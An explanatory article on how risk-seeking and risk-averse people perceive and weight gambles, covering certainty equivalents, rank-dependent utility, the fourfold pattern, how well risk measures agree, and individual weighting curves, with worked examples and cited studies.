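# How risk-seeking and risk-averse people perceive gambles

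## What do risk-seeking, risk-averse and risk perception mean?

A person's risk attitude is how readily they gamble. Risk seekers tend to prefer a gamble to a sure sum equal to its average payoff, while risk-averse people tend to prefer the sure sum. Risk perception is how risky an option looks to the person choosing. Decision theorists, psychologists and experimental economists have mostly studied risk attitude and risk perception separately, but the two may be linked. People who gamble readily may do so partly because they underestimate the danger.

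Anna and Ben each hold a ticket for a gamble that pays €15 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected value is its average payoff, the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability: 0.5 × €15 + 0.5 × €0 = €7.50. Anna would sell her ticket for as little as €6.31, while Ben wants at least €9 for his. These amounts are their certainty equivalents, the sure amounts they find exactly as good as the gamble. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. Anna's is €1.19, the amount she gives up on average to avoid the uncertainty. Ben's is −€1.50 because he wants more than the average payoff to give up the gamble. For this gamble, Anna is risk-averse, Ben is risk-seeking, and someone who valued the ticket at €7.50 would be risk-neutral.

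### Three explanations for the same price

Economists traditionally explain Anna's price by the curvature of her utility, the subjective value she puts on money. In expected utility theory, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose Anna's utility is u(x) = x^0.8. The curve flattens as the sums grow, so the second €7.50 adds less utility than the first. The utility of €15 is about 8.73, and half of that is 4.36, which is the utility of a sure €6.31. Ben's price follows from a curve that bends the other way, with an exponent of about 1.36.

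Decision weights offer another explanation. A decision weight is how much an outcome counts in a person's choice, and it can differ from the outcome's probability. Rank-dependent utility, a theory that the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, values a gamble with two outcomes as

w(p)u(high) + (1 − w(p))u(low)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and w(p) is its decision weight. The worse outcome gets whatever weight remains. If Anna values money in plain proportion to its amount, so that u(x) = x, a weight of just over 0.42 on the €15 also brings her to €6.31. Ben's €9 requires a weight of 0.60. That leaves only 0.40 for the empty ticket, although it comes up half the time: Ben underweights the bad outcome.

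Or one of them may be wrong about the odds. If Anna thinks the ticket wins 42% of the time and Ben thinks it wins 60% of the time, they can arrive at their two prices even if both treat money and chance in the ordinary way.

| What departs from the risk-neutral case | Anna, €6.31 | Ben, €9 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the utility curve | 0.80 | about 1.36 |
| Decision weight of the €15 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
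| Believed chance of the €15 | 42% | 60% |

A single price is not enough to distinguish these explanations, and in real people they occur together. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, treat risk attitude as the result of utility and weighting together. Their typical participant had a utility exponent of 0.88, and their fitted curve gives an even chance a weight of about 0.42. Someone with both would price the €15 ticket at about €5.61. The curvature alone would give €6.82, and the weighting alone would give Anna's €6.31.

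The word "rank" in the theory's name matters once a gamble has three or more outcomes. The weight of a middle outcome is then w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing better). Earlier models transformed each probability separately, so they could predict that people would choose a gamble plainly worse than another. Using rank removes that flaw, but there is little evidence that people's weights follow rank. Bernheim and Sprenger (2019), in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, changed the rank of payoffs and estimated that the relative weights changed by between −3% and +3%, with no sign of even modest sensitivity to rank. The dispute doesn't matter for a ticket like Anna's, because the older and newer versions of prospect theory are identical when a gamble has two outcomes and both are gains.

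### The weighting curve

To compare people's weights, researchers need the whole curve from impossible to certain. A common formula for it is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

In terms of odds, the formula raises p/(1 − p) to the power γ and then multiplies it by δ. When δ and γ are both 1, the weight equals the probability. Pachur and Hertwig (2019), in *The weight of uncertain events*, describe γ as probability sensitivity and δ as elevation.

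Raising δ therefore lifts the curve at every probability between 0 and 1, so good outcomes count for more and bad ones for less. At p = 0.5 the formula reduces to δ/(1 + δ) whatever γ is, so Ben's weight of 0.60 corresponds to a δ of 1.5 and Anna's 0.42 to a δ of about 0.73. Lowering γ below 1 makes the curve flatter in the middle and steeper at both ends. The person then reacts strongly when an impossible outcome becomes possible or a likely one becomes certain, and weakly to changes in between.

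Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, report a γ of 0.69 and a δ of 0.77 for the median responses of 40 people. In the formula, these values give a 5% chance a weight of about 0.09, a 50% chance 0.44 and a 95% chance 0.85. The curve crosses the line of correct weighting near p = 0.30. Raising the chance from 0% to 5% adds about 0.09 to the weight, while raising it from 20% to 25% adds less than 0.04.

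These are medians, and individuals vary widely around them. The medians don't show who has the high curve. The natural parameter to compare between risk seekers and everyone else is δ.

### Prospect theory and the fourfold pattern

Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed prospect theory as an alternative to expected utility. Under this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current position. A central part of the theory is that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, instead of weighting outcomes by the probabilities themselves. For losses, this weighting applies to the chance of losing.

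The result is four different risk attitudes in the same person. Tversky and Wakker tabulate the median certainty equivalents from the 1992 experiment (the last two columns here follow by arithmetic):

| Gamble | Certainty equivalent | Expected value | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $14 | $5 | −$9, risk seeking |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $78 | $95 | $17, risk-averse |
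| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$8 | −$5 | $3, risk-averse |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$84 | −$95 | −$11, risk seeking |

Prelec explains in *The Probability Weighting Function* that overweighting a small probability makes a lottery ticket more attractive and a rare accident more frightening. Underweighting a large probability makes a likely gain less attractive and a likely loss less frightening.

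Economists had tried to explain this pattern without any weighting, using utility curves that bend one way over some sums and the other way over others. Tversky and Wakker reject this explanation because the pattern appears over a wide range of payoffs, whereas a bend in the utility of money has to occur at some particular amount.

In the 1992 experiment, 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed them a gamble beside seven sure sums and asked whether they preferred the gamble or the sum in each case. It then repeated the exercise with a finer list of sums around the point where the student had switched. Twenty-two of the 25 showed the whole fourfold pattern. The students received a flat $25 whatever they chose, though Tversky and Kahneman cite other experiments in which real stakes changed little. *Replicating patterns of prospect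 theory for decision under risk* (2020) tested the broader theory by putting the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 12 of the 13 theoretical contrasts replicated.

Researchers are less sure how much of the pattern comes from the way they ask the question. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) finds that the fourfold pattern is far weaker when people choose directly between two options than when they put a price on a gamble. It suggests that comparing a gamble with a list of sure sums is hard, and that hard comparisons pull answers toward the middle of the scale, so people overprice long shots and underprice near-certainties. The same model implies that the pattern should reverse if people name a probability instead of a price. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, finds apparent probability weighting even in payments that involve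 no risk, but *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* attributes this result to participants who had misunderstood the task. In any case, researchers infer decision weights from people's choices, so the weights may partly reflect how those choices were presented.

The fourfold pattern also makes it harder to single out some people as "risk seekers". Nearly everyone in the 1992 experiment sought risk when gains were unlikely or losses were likely, and nearly everyone underweighted the bad outcome in those gambles. So the claim that risk seekers underweight the bad outcome has to mean that they give it less weight than other people do on the same gamble.

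### Belief and weight

It is tempting to read a high decision weight as a high estimate. Wakker (2004), in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief*, warns against it with an outcome that has a known probability of .001 and a decision weight of .01. The person need not think the outcome ten times likelier than it is. He or she may know the figure perfectly well and still let the outcome count for ten times as much. (Buyers of lottery tickets can often quote the odds.)

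Separating belief from weighting is easy in principle with dice and roulette wheels, because the experimenter states the probability and any remaining distortion is weighting. Most real choices come without stated probabilities, so Wakker proposes a way to separate the two using only what people choose. For example, if someone can win €100 if it rains tomorrow, the experimenter finds the known chance of winning €100 that the person likes exactly as much. If that chance is 30%, then 0.3 is the belief component, and the person's ordinary weighting curve converts it into a decision weight.

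The belief component can include some dislike of unknown odds. In a problem by Daniel Ellsberg, most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whether they are betting on red or black. By Wakker's procedure, their "beliefs" about red and black in the unknown urn therefore add up to less than 1. The other approach is to ask people what they think the chance is, which gives a probability judgment, and then compare their answer with their choices. With either approach, a single bet is not enough to infer a belief.

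### Perceived risk

Perceived risk is how risky a person says an option is, usually on a rating scale. It need not be a probability, or an estimate of anything that has a correct value. Weber, Anderson and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Theory of Perceived Risk and Attractiveness*, noted that there is no behavioural standard for checking a risk rating, and they likened risk to beauty, which people readily judge without being able to define. Researchers can check whether a person's 90% forecasts of rain are well calibrated by counting how often it rains, but they have no such check for a rating of "7 out of 10 risky".

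Risk perception does follow some patterns. *A critical perspective on the conceptualization of risk* (Holzmeister, Huber and Palan, 2021), a review of how finance researchers use the word "risk", reports that people rate a gamble as riskier when every payoff is multiplied by the same number above 1. Anna would probably call a ticket for €15,000 or nothing riskier than her ticket for €15 or nothing, even though the chance of ending up with nothing is one half in both.

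Risk ratings also don't track the variance of returns, the textbook measure of financial risk. In *What Drives Risk Perception?* (2020), 2,213 finance professionals and 4,559 laypeople in nine countries rated investments with equal expected returns. Variance did not influence how risky the investments looked. Skewness, which is how lopsided the possible returns are, was the only property that systematically affected the professionals' ratings.

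Perceived risk also differs from dislike. Weber and colleagues found that people generally rated the lotteries they considered riskier as less attractive, but that the two ratings differed systematically. Ganzach, Ellis and colleagues (2008), in *On the perception and operationalization of risk perception*, criticise a widely known set of questions for picking up how attractive a situation is, and recommend asking how risky it is instead. This matters for studying risk types because if a rating of "risk" partly measures whether people like an option, people who like gambles will rate them as less risky largely because of how risk is measured.

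When perceived risk is measured separately, a bold choice can be explained in two ways. Ben may see the same danger as Anna and mind it less, or he may see less danger. Weber and Milliman (1997), in *Perceived Risk Attitudes*, tried to distinguish these explanations by looking at whether a person prefers the option they judge to be riskier. That preference is the person's perceived-risk attitude. Someone who chooses objectively very risky investments can still be risk-averse in this sense if they consider those investments safe.

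### The claim in three parts

Holzmeister and colleagues find it intuitively plausible that a risk-averse person will see more risk in a given action than a risk seeker will, though they add that research had yet to address how preference and perception interact. The suspicion about bold people goes well beyond that conjecture. It combines three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others:

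- **Risk type and perception are correlated.** People who gamble more also rate gambles as less risky, or think the bad outcome less likely. A correlation would be enough to establish this, and it would leave open which way the influence runs.
- **Risk seekers underweight the bad outcome.** They let it count for less than its probability, and for less than risk-averse people do. Showing this takes gambles with known probabilities and some way of keeping weights apart from utility.
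- **Risk seekers therefore take more risk than they intend.** Intended risk is the risk a person would accept with correct probabilities and an unchanged attitude to outcomes and risk.

The last claim is the hardest to establish, as Ben's €9 price shows. If he asks €9 because he thinks the ticket has a 60% chance of winning, he would lower his price to €7.50 on learning that the true chance is 50%, so by refusing €8 he would be keeping a risk he does not want. If he asks €9 because his utility curve bends upward, he has made no error, and €9 is what the ticket is worth to him. If he knows the chance is 50% but weights it as 0.60, whether he has made an error depends on whether that weight is part of his attitude to risk or a mistake in applying it.

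## Are there stable risk types?

When we call Ben a risk seeker because of his price for one ticket, we treat him as a type of person. "Type" has three meanings in research on risk. It can be a cut on a continuous scale, so that everyone above a certain score counts as a risk seeker, just as everyone above a certain height counts as tall. It can be a cluster of people with similar profiles, such as people who take risks with money but are careful about their health. Or it can be a lasting trait, so that people who are bolder than most this year will still be bolder than most in ten years. Researchers can make a cut in any set of scores, but whether clusters or lasting traits exist depends on what people are like.

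### How researchers sort people

The simplest way to measure people's attitudes to risk is to ask them. In the general risk question, which several large surveys use, people rate from 0 to 10 whether they are generally fully prepared to take risks or try to avoid them. The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT) lists 30 activities that involve ethical, financial, health, recreational or social risks, such as camping in the wilderness or putting 5% of one's annual income into a very speculative stock. People rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to do each one. In the full version, they also rate how risky each activity seems and how much they would benefit from it, which lets researchers estimate perceived-risk attitude as Weber and Milliman define it.

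Economists tend to prefer choices with real money. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, offered people a list of ten choices between a safer gamble that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff was 10% for both gambles in the first row and rose by ten percentage points per row to 100%. The riskier gamble has the higher expected value from the fifth row onward, so a risk-neutral person picks the safer gamble four times and then switches. Risk-averse people switch later and risk seekers switch earlier. If Anna and Ben had the utility curves that could explain their ticket prices, Anna would pick the safer gamble five times and Ben three times, each only one row away from risk neutrality.

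In the bomb task, a person collects boxes from a grid of 100 and earns a fixed sum for each, but one box hides a bomb that wipes out the earnings. Someone who stops at k boxes keeps the money with probability (100 − k)/100. *Eliciting risk attitudes* (Crosetto, 2025) shows that the best stopping point for someone with a utility curve of x^r is 100r/(1 + r). A risk-neutral person stops at 50 boxes, Anna at about 44 and Ben at about 58.

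The balloon task is similar, except that players don't know the odds. Each pump inflates a balloon on a screen and earns money, but the balloon may burst. Researchers count the pumps, and that count reflects both a player's willingness to gamble and their belief about how likely the balloon is to burst.

### How many people are risk seekers?

Most people are risk-averse in lottery experiments, even when only a few dollars are at stake. Holt and Laury tested students and business school faculty at three American universities. Adding up their finer categories gives these shares:

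| Stakes | Risk-seeking | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few dollars, paid in cash | 8% | 26% | 66% |
| 20 times as much, hypothetical | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| 20 times as much, paid in cash | 6% | 13% | 81% |

The share of risk seekers was more than twice as high when the large payoffs were hypothetical as when they were real. The share also depends on the cutoff researchers choose. Holt and Laury counted anyone who made four safe choices as risk-neutral. That category covers utility exponents from 0.85 to 1.15, so it includes people with a mild taste for risk.

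Later experiments confirm that risk aversion is the norm. Filippin and Crosetto (2016) collected data on 7,654 participants from 54 published studies that used the Holt-Laury list. On average, participants chose the safer gamble 57% of the time, while a risk-neutral person would choose it 40% of the time in the original list. About 16% gave inconsistent answers, switching back and forth or picking a plainly worse option, such as a sure $2.00 over a sure $3.85.

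These shares apply to gains. Laury and Holt found that more than half of the people who were risk-averse for gains became risk-seeking for hypothetical losses, in line with the fourfold pattern. With cash payments, this reversal was much less common, and most people were close to risk-neutral for losses.

Whether a person is classed as risk-seeking or risk-averse also depends on the task. In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students four tasks: the bomb task, the Holt-Laury list, a choice among six gambles, and a list of choices between one gamble and various sure sums. About 72% were risk-averse in all four, and the other 28% made a risk-seeking choice in at least one. A researcher who used a single task would have labelled some of that 28% as risk seekers and missed the rest. Differences between groups can also depend on the task. Filippin and Crosetto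 found that women were significantly more risk-averse than men in only 5 of the 54 published Holt-Laury studies, although other lottery tasks regularly show such a difference.

### How well the measures match

If risk seeking is a single trait, people who seek risk on one measure should seek it on the others. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each spent a day completing 39 measures. Some were questionnaires about willingness to take risks, some were behavioural tasks such as lotteries and the balloon task, and some asked how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling. Six months later, 109 participants repeated all the measures.

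Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) did the same on a far larger scale in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They combined data from 33 long-running panels, covering 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. The table gives average correlations between measures, where 1 means that two measures put people in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. The last three rows show how steady each kind of measure is over time.

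| | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Between different questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Between different frequency reports | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Between different tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Between questionnaires and tasks | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Steadiness of questionnaires | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Steadiness of frequency reports | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Steadiness of tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 |

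The two sets of stability figures aren't quite comparable, because Frey and colleagues report the correlation between two sessions, while Bagaïni and colleagues estimate reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Both teams found that the tasks were the least stable measures. In the Basel and Berlin data, the rankings of participants on different tasks agreed little more than random rankings would.

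Data from METARET, a project that pools risk experiments, support the same conclusion. *What are we measuring when we measure risk attitudes?* (Crosetto, 2022), which covers 17,321 participants, reports no correlation above 0.35 between any two tasks, and low correlations between tasks and questionnaires. Holzmeister and Stefan found correlations of 0.22 to 0.37 among their four tasks.

Random error, which would lower the correlations even if the tasks all measured one trait, doesn't seem to be the main reason they are low. When Frey and colleagues corrected for measurement error, the correlations rose but the gap between questionnaires and tasks remained. In the larger data set, differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures matched. Whether two measures were of the same kind and covered the same part of life mattered much more. According to Holzmeister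 and Stefan's summary, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) also found substantial inconsistency across six tasks after allowing for measurement error and people's skill with numbers.

Self-reports give better evidence of a lasting trait. Frey and colleagues calculated a general factor, a single score for what many measures have in common. People's scores on it six months apart correlated at 0.85, higher than for nearly any single measure. But the factor accounts for only about 19% of the variation across the 39 measures, and almost none of the variation in the tasks. Bagaïni and colleagues found that self-reported risk-taking is somewhat less stable than the main personality traits, and is most stable in middle age. Reports of how often people take particular risks vary widely in reliability, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks.

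### Why questionnaires are steadier

Answers to the single general risk question are steadier than paid choices, even though nothing is at stake. To learn how people arrive at their answers, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020), in *How people know their risk preference*, put the question to 3,493 people in Germany and then asked what had come to mind. People mostly recalled voluntary decisions with real consequences, such as investing money, moving house, changing career or climbing mountains. Among those who named identifiable risks, 53% clearly described risks they had taken and 2% described risks they had avoided.

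An answer on the 0 to 10 scale is therefore a rough summary of many past decisions, and people will mostly remember the same decisions next year. A lottery task records a small sample of behaviour in an unfamiliar setting. Bagaïni and colleagues add that tasks partly measure numerical skill, and that a highly structured laboratory task may leave little room for people's usual tendencies. A task's layout may also affect what people focus on, such as the best prize in one task and the chance of losing everything in another.

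People could hold a stable but mistaken picture of themselves. Arslan and colleagues checked this by having readers guess each person's answer from the short text alone. The guesses had a modest correlation of 0.27 with the actual answers, but the texts were brief, and the result suggests that people's examples carry some information others can recognise. Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with reports from people who knew the person, while behavioural tasks correlated at only about 0.1.

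Confusion doesn't fully explain why people take more risk in some tasks than in others. After each task, Holzmeister and Stefan asked the students how risky their choice had been. On average, the students rated their choices as riskier in the tasks where they had taken more risk. They seem to have known when they were taking more risk, so Holzmeister and Stefan hesitate to call their choices inconsistent.

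Self-reports have a drawback for studying risk perception, because people judge their boldness by the risks they remember taking, and they remember something as a risk only if it seemed risky to them. A climber who considers climbing safe may leave it out and give herself a low score for risk-taking. If risk seekers do see less danger, some of them will not describe themselves as risk seekers, and a questionnaire will understate the link between seeking risk and seeing less danger.

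### Do people fall into clusters?

Even if boldness varies by domain, some combinations might be common enough to count as types. Researchers looked for such combinations in the DOSPERT answers of 3,123 American adults recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They reduced each person's 30 answers to seven scores, one for general risk-taking and six for particular domains. They then compared models that treat the population as a mixture of one to ten groups. The model with seven groups fitted best, but only four of them stood out clearly from what shuffled data would produce.

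| Group | Share of sample | Compared with the average person |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 21% | More risk-averse, except in social and ethical matters |
| Recreational adventurers | 18% | More risk-averse in general, bolder in recreation |
| Financial gamblers | 15% | Bolder with investments and gambling, more careful about health |
| Daredevils | 13% | Bolder in most domains, average in investing, more careful socially |

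About a third of the participants did not fit any of the four groups. The groups differed in age and sex, and men's odds of being daredevils rather than cautious were nearly six times women's.

The researchers split the sample at random and repeated the analysis in each part, so the groups are unlikely to be due to chance. But everyone answered only once, so it's unclear whether a daredevil would still be one a month or ten years later. The groups are also based entirely on self-reports and might not apply to lotteries. Only the daredevils fit the everyday idea of a risk seeker, and even they don't seek risk in everything.

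Broader personality traits don't sort people into risk types. Frey and colleagues had personality scores for 297 of their participants, collected about two years earlier. People with higher general risk scores tended to be more open to experience and more extraverted, and less conscientious and agreeable, but all these associations were weak. Sensation seeking, the appetite for new and intense experiences, is harder to separate because researchers often treat it as a form of risk-taking. Frey and colleagues included four sensation-seeking scales among their 39 measures, so it is related to their general factor partly because those scales helped define that factor.

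### What "risk seeker" can mean

The evidence supports using "risk seeker" in a limited sense, for someone who was more willing to take risks than other people, or than a risk-neutral person would be, on a particular measure and in a particular domain. It is reasonable to expect much of that difference to last if it was measured by self-report, but not if it was measured by a single lottery task. If a task's scores correlate at 0.25 from one occasion to the next, a group that scores two standard deviations above average the first time will average only half a standard deviation above it when retested.

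This noise also hides links between risk type and perception. When the errors in two measures are unrelated, the correlation that researchers observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose bolder people see less risk, with a true correlation of −0.50, and ratings of perceived risk have a reliability of 0.64. Researchers who measure boldness with a task whose reliability is 0.25 should expect to observe a correlation of only −0.20. With a questionnaire whose reliability is 0.61, they should expect about −0.31. They would need about 30 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.50 at the usual 5% significance level, but about 190 for a correlation of −0.20. A small study that finds no difference in perception between risk types is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Dividing people into "seekers"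 and "averse" makes a real difference even harder to detect, because it discards the differences within each group.

Noise can also create a false link between boldness and risk perception. Someone who stops the bomb task at a random number will look risk-seeking about half the time, whereas most attentive players look risk-averse. If careless participants also rate risks carelessly, the apparent risk seekers may seem to perceive risk differently only because more of them were not paying attention. Differences in numerical skill can mislead in a similar way. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found small positive correlations between cognitive ability and self-reported risk tolerance. For behavioural tasks, the average correlation was about zero but varied greatly between tasks. Researchers can reduce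 these problems by measuring boldness and perception separately, using several measures of each, and checking that participants understood the task.

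## How do risk seekers weight the chances in a gamble?

To estimate one person's weighting curve, researchers need that person's prices for many gambles. In *Rationality on the rise*, Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010) collected such prices from 153 people recruited on two university campuses in Beijing. For each of 56 gambles, participants received a sheet with 20 sure sums, evenly spaced between the gamble's two payoffs, and marked whether they preferred each sum to the gamble. A person's price, or certainty equivalent, was the midpoint between the smallest sum they accepted and the next lower sum.

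One of the gambles paid 20 yuan with probability 0.5 and otherwise 7 yuan. If a person values money in proportion to its amount, the price gives the decision weight directly:

w(p) = (price − lower payoff) / (higher payoff − lower payoff)

Someone who prices this gamble at 13 yuan gives the better outcome a weight of 6/13, or about 0.46. Prices for gambles with other probabilities give the other points on the curve. Because most people's utility may not be linear, a computer searches for the utility exponent, γ and δ that best fit all the prices. Fehr-Duda and colleagues treat δ as an indicator of optimism, which is consistent with the link Dohmen and colleagues report between δ and dispositional optimism.

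### What a higher curve does to a bad outcome

Suppose two people both have linear utility and a γ of 0.6, but the bolder one has a δ of 1.3 and the more cautious one a δ of 0.7. For the ticket that pays €15 half the time, the bolder person's weight on winning is 1.3/2.3, or 0.565, and their price is €8.48. The cautious person's weight is 0.412 and their price is €6.18. The table shows how the same two people treat tickets with other chances of getting nothing.

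| Chance of nothing | Its weight, δ = 1.3 | Its weight, δ = 0.7 | Price, δ = 1.3 | Price, δ = 0.7 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.20 | €13.26 | €12.06 | €14.25 |
| 25% | 0.28 | 0.42 | €10.73 | €8.63 | €11.25 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.59 | €8.48 | €6.18 | €7.50 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.73 | €6.03 | €3.99 | €3.75 |
| 95% | 0.82 | 0.89 | €2.73 | €1.60 | €0.75 |

The bolder person gives the empty ticket less weight than the cautious person does in every row, but in the top row that weight is still more than twice the true 5% chance. When the bad outcome is rare, both people overweight it and are risk-averse. The bolder person starts to underweight the bad outcome once its chance exceeds about 34%, and the cautious person once it exceeds about 71%.

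In general, a person underweights a bad outcome that has probability q when

δ > ((1 − q)/q)^(1 − γ)

With a γ of 0.6, δ has to exceed about 3.2 for a person to underweight a 5% chance of nothing, and about 6.3 for a 1% chance. The threshold depends heavily on γ. At a γ of 0.9, a δ of 1.35 is enough to underweight the 5% chance, and at a γ of 1, a person with any δ above 1 underweights every bad outcome.

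A higher curve therefore supports only the weak claim that risk seekers give the bad outcome less weight than risk-averse people do. A stronger claim is that they give it less weight than its probability. A bold person with a typical γ would do this when considering a business that will probably fail, but not when facing a one-in-twenty chance of an accident.

### How far people's curves differ

Gonzalez and Wu (1999) had ten people price 165 gambles each and fitted a separate curve for every person. δ ranged from 0.21 to 1.51, so the weight of an even chance ranged from about 0.17 to 0.60. γ ranged from 0.15 to 0.89. Jiang (2013) notes in *Three Papers on Risk and Personality* that four of the ten did not show the usual tendency for the weights of a chance and its complement, such as 30% and 70%, to add up to less than 1. In the formula, this happens exactly when δ is not below 1, so a minority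 of ordinary participants had a raised curve like that of the bolder person in the table.

Ten people are too few to estimate how common each kind of curve is. Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) analysed the choices of 448 people, with 179 and 118 in two Zurich groups and 151 in Beijing. They used a mixture model like the one applied to the DOSPERT answers, but with a weighting curve for each type. The computer starts with provisional curves and calculates how likely each person is to belong to each type. It then uses those probabilities to refit the curves, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. In all three data sets, about 80% of people weighted probabilities non-linearly, and about 20% came close to maximising expected value. The model assigned nearly everyone clearly to one type.

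In the *Supplement to “Risk and Rationality”* (2010), Bruhin and colleagues split the majority, who weight probabilities non-linearly, into two groups and analyse men and women separately. The figures below are for gains, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

| Type | Share | γ | δ | Weight of a 5% chance of the worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, near-linear | 18% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
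| Men, strongly bent curve | 33% | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Men, less bent curve | 49% | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Women, near-linear | 24% | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Women, higher bent curve | 37% | 0.32 | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| Women, lower bent curve | 39% | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

None of the six types underweights a 5% chance of the worse outcome. Even the women with the highest curve weight it at five times its probability, because their γ, or sensitivity to probability, is so low. The men's types differ mainly in γ, so the model mostly separates men by how sensitive they are to probability. There is no "risk seeker" type, and the 20% with near-linear curves are close to risk-neutral rather than risk-seeking.

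A person's weighting curve can also change with the stakes. The gambles in Beijing came in a low-stakes version, with payoffs of 4 to 55 yuan, and a high-stakes version, with payoffs of 65 to 950 yuan. The average participant had about 700 yuan a month to spend. At the higher stakes, people became more risk-averse for gains. Fehr-Duda and colleagues found that participants' utility curves had hardly changed, but that the 73% with non-linear weighting now gave the better outcome less weight across a wide range of probabilities. The other 27% behaved as before. For losses, there was no consistent change. Comparisons between risk types therefore have to hold the stakes fixed.

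### Motivated, impulsive and affective people

Capra, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Can Personality Type Explain Heterogeneity in Probability Distortions?*, studied whether personality predicts who has the higher curve. Their participants were 48 students and staff at Emory University, 32 of them women. In each choice, participants could take a sure sum or a gamble that paid 1,000 units of laboratory money (worth $16) or nothing. The chance of winning was 1%, 10%, 20%, 37%, 80%, 90% or 99%. The computer lowered the next sure sum offered for that gamble if the person took the sure sum, and raised it if they took the gamble. The steps shrank as the person switched back and forth, until the offers closed in on the certainty equivalent. Most people made more than 50 choices, and one of these, drawn at random, determined their payment.

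The participants also completed four personality questionnaires on extraversion, neuroticism and related traits; sensitivity to reward and punishment; impulsiveness; and whether people pursue success or try to prevent failure. The researchers grouped people with similar answers and found three clusters. They left out one man who formed a cluster of his own and one woman who had not finished the questionnaires.

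- The nine "motivated" people scored above average on drive and response to reward, and below average on impulsiveness and emotional reactivity.
- The 21 "impulsive" people scored above average only on impulsiveness.
- The 16 "affective" people were emotionally reactive and inhibited, and scored low on impulsiveness.

Jiang gives the weighting and utility estimates for each cluster, with the median first and the mean in brackets:

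| Cluster | γ | δ | Utility exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 0.48 (0.91) | 1.03 (1.67) | 0.45 (0.40) |
| Impulsive | 0.87 (1.06) | 0.73 (0.90) | 0.52 (0.65) |
| Affective | 0.50 (0.67) | 0.78 (0.87) | 0.44 (0.58) |

Capra and colleagues conclude that motivated people found gambling more attractive, since their δ was higher, and that impulsive people were best at telling intermediate probabilities apart, since their γ was higher. The statistical support is weak. The p-value for the overall difference between the clusters was 0.056. The motivated cluster's δ differed from the affective cluster's (p = 0.048) and the impulsive cluster's (p = 0.054), and the impulsive cluster's γ differed from the affective cluster's (p = 0.034). Three clusters and three parameters give nine such comparisons, and none of these results would be significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

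One woman's δ estimate of 5 also raises the motivated cluster's mean from about 1.25 to 1.67. Eight of the nine people in this cluster were women, and the cluster was on average more than five years older than the others, so age or sex may account for some of the difference.

It isn't clear that the motivated people were more risk-seeking than the impulsive ones. Their weighting curve was higher, but their utility exponent was lower, which makes a person more cautious. With the mean values from the table, a 50% chance of 1,000 units is worth about 308 units to a motivated person and 315 to an impulsive one, both far below the expected value of 500.

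The estimates for individual participants are more informative about risk seekers. By the fitted formulas, seven of the 48 would price an even chance of the prize above 500. All seven have a δ above 1, and six of them also have a γ between 0.87 and 1.20, well above the 0.6 in the worked example. These six would underweight even a 5% chance of nothing, compared with only eight of the other 41 participants. So unusually bold people may underweight a rare bad outcome, even though the average curve rules this out. The evidence is weak, because it rests on seven people and on a procedure that had trouble separating utility from weighting.

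### The same people facing gains and losses

Psychologists who study impulsiveness describe risky choice as probability discounting, the loss in an outcome's value as it becomes less certain. The simplest formula is

value = amount / (1 + h × odds against)

where the odds against an outcome are (1 − p)/p and h is the person's discount rate. With linear utility, this is the weighting formula again, with γ equal to 1 and δ equal to 1/h. Someone with an h of 0.5 treats an even chance of €15 as worth €10, just as someone with a δ of 2 does.

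A low h makes a person risk-seeking for gains but risk-averse for losses. An even chance of losing €15 then feels like a sure loss of €10, so the person would pay up to €10 to avoid it. If risk seeking is a general attitude, risk seekers should therefore discount gains little and losses a lot.

In *Probability Discounting of Gains and Losses*, Shead and Hodgins (2009) found that among 60 college students whose choices affected their pay, those who discounted gains more tended to discount losses less. They infer that risk attitude reflects how much weight a person gives to the lowest outcome, which is getting nothing in a gamble over gains and losing money in a gamble over losses. On their account, risk-averse people overweight that outcome and risk seekers underweight it.

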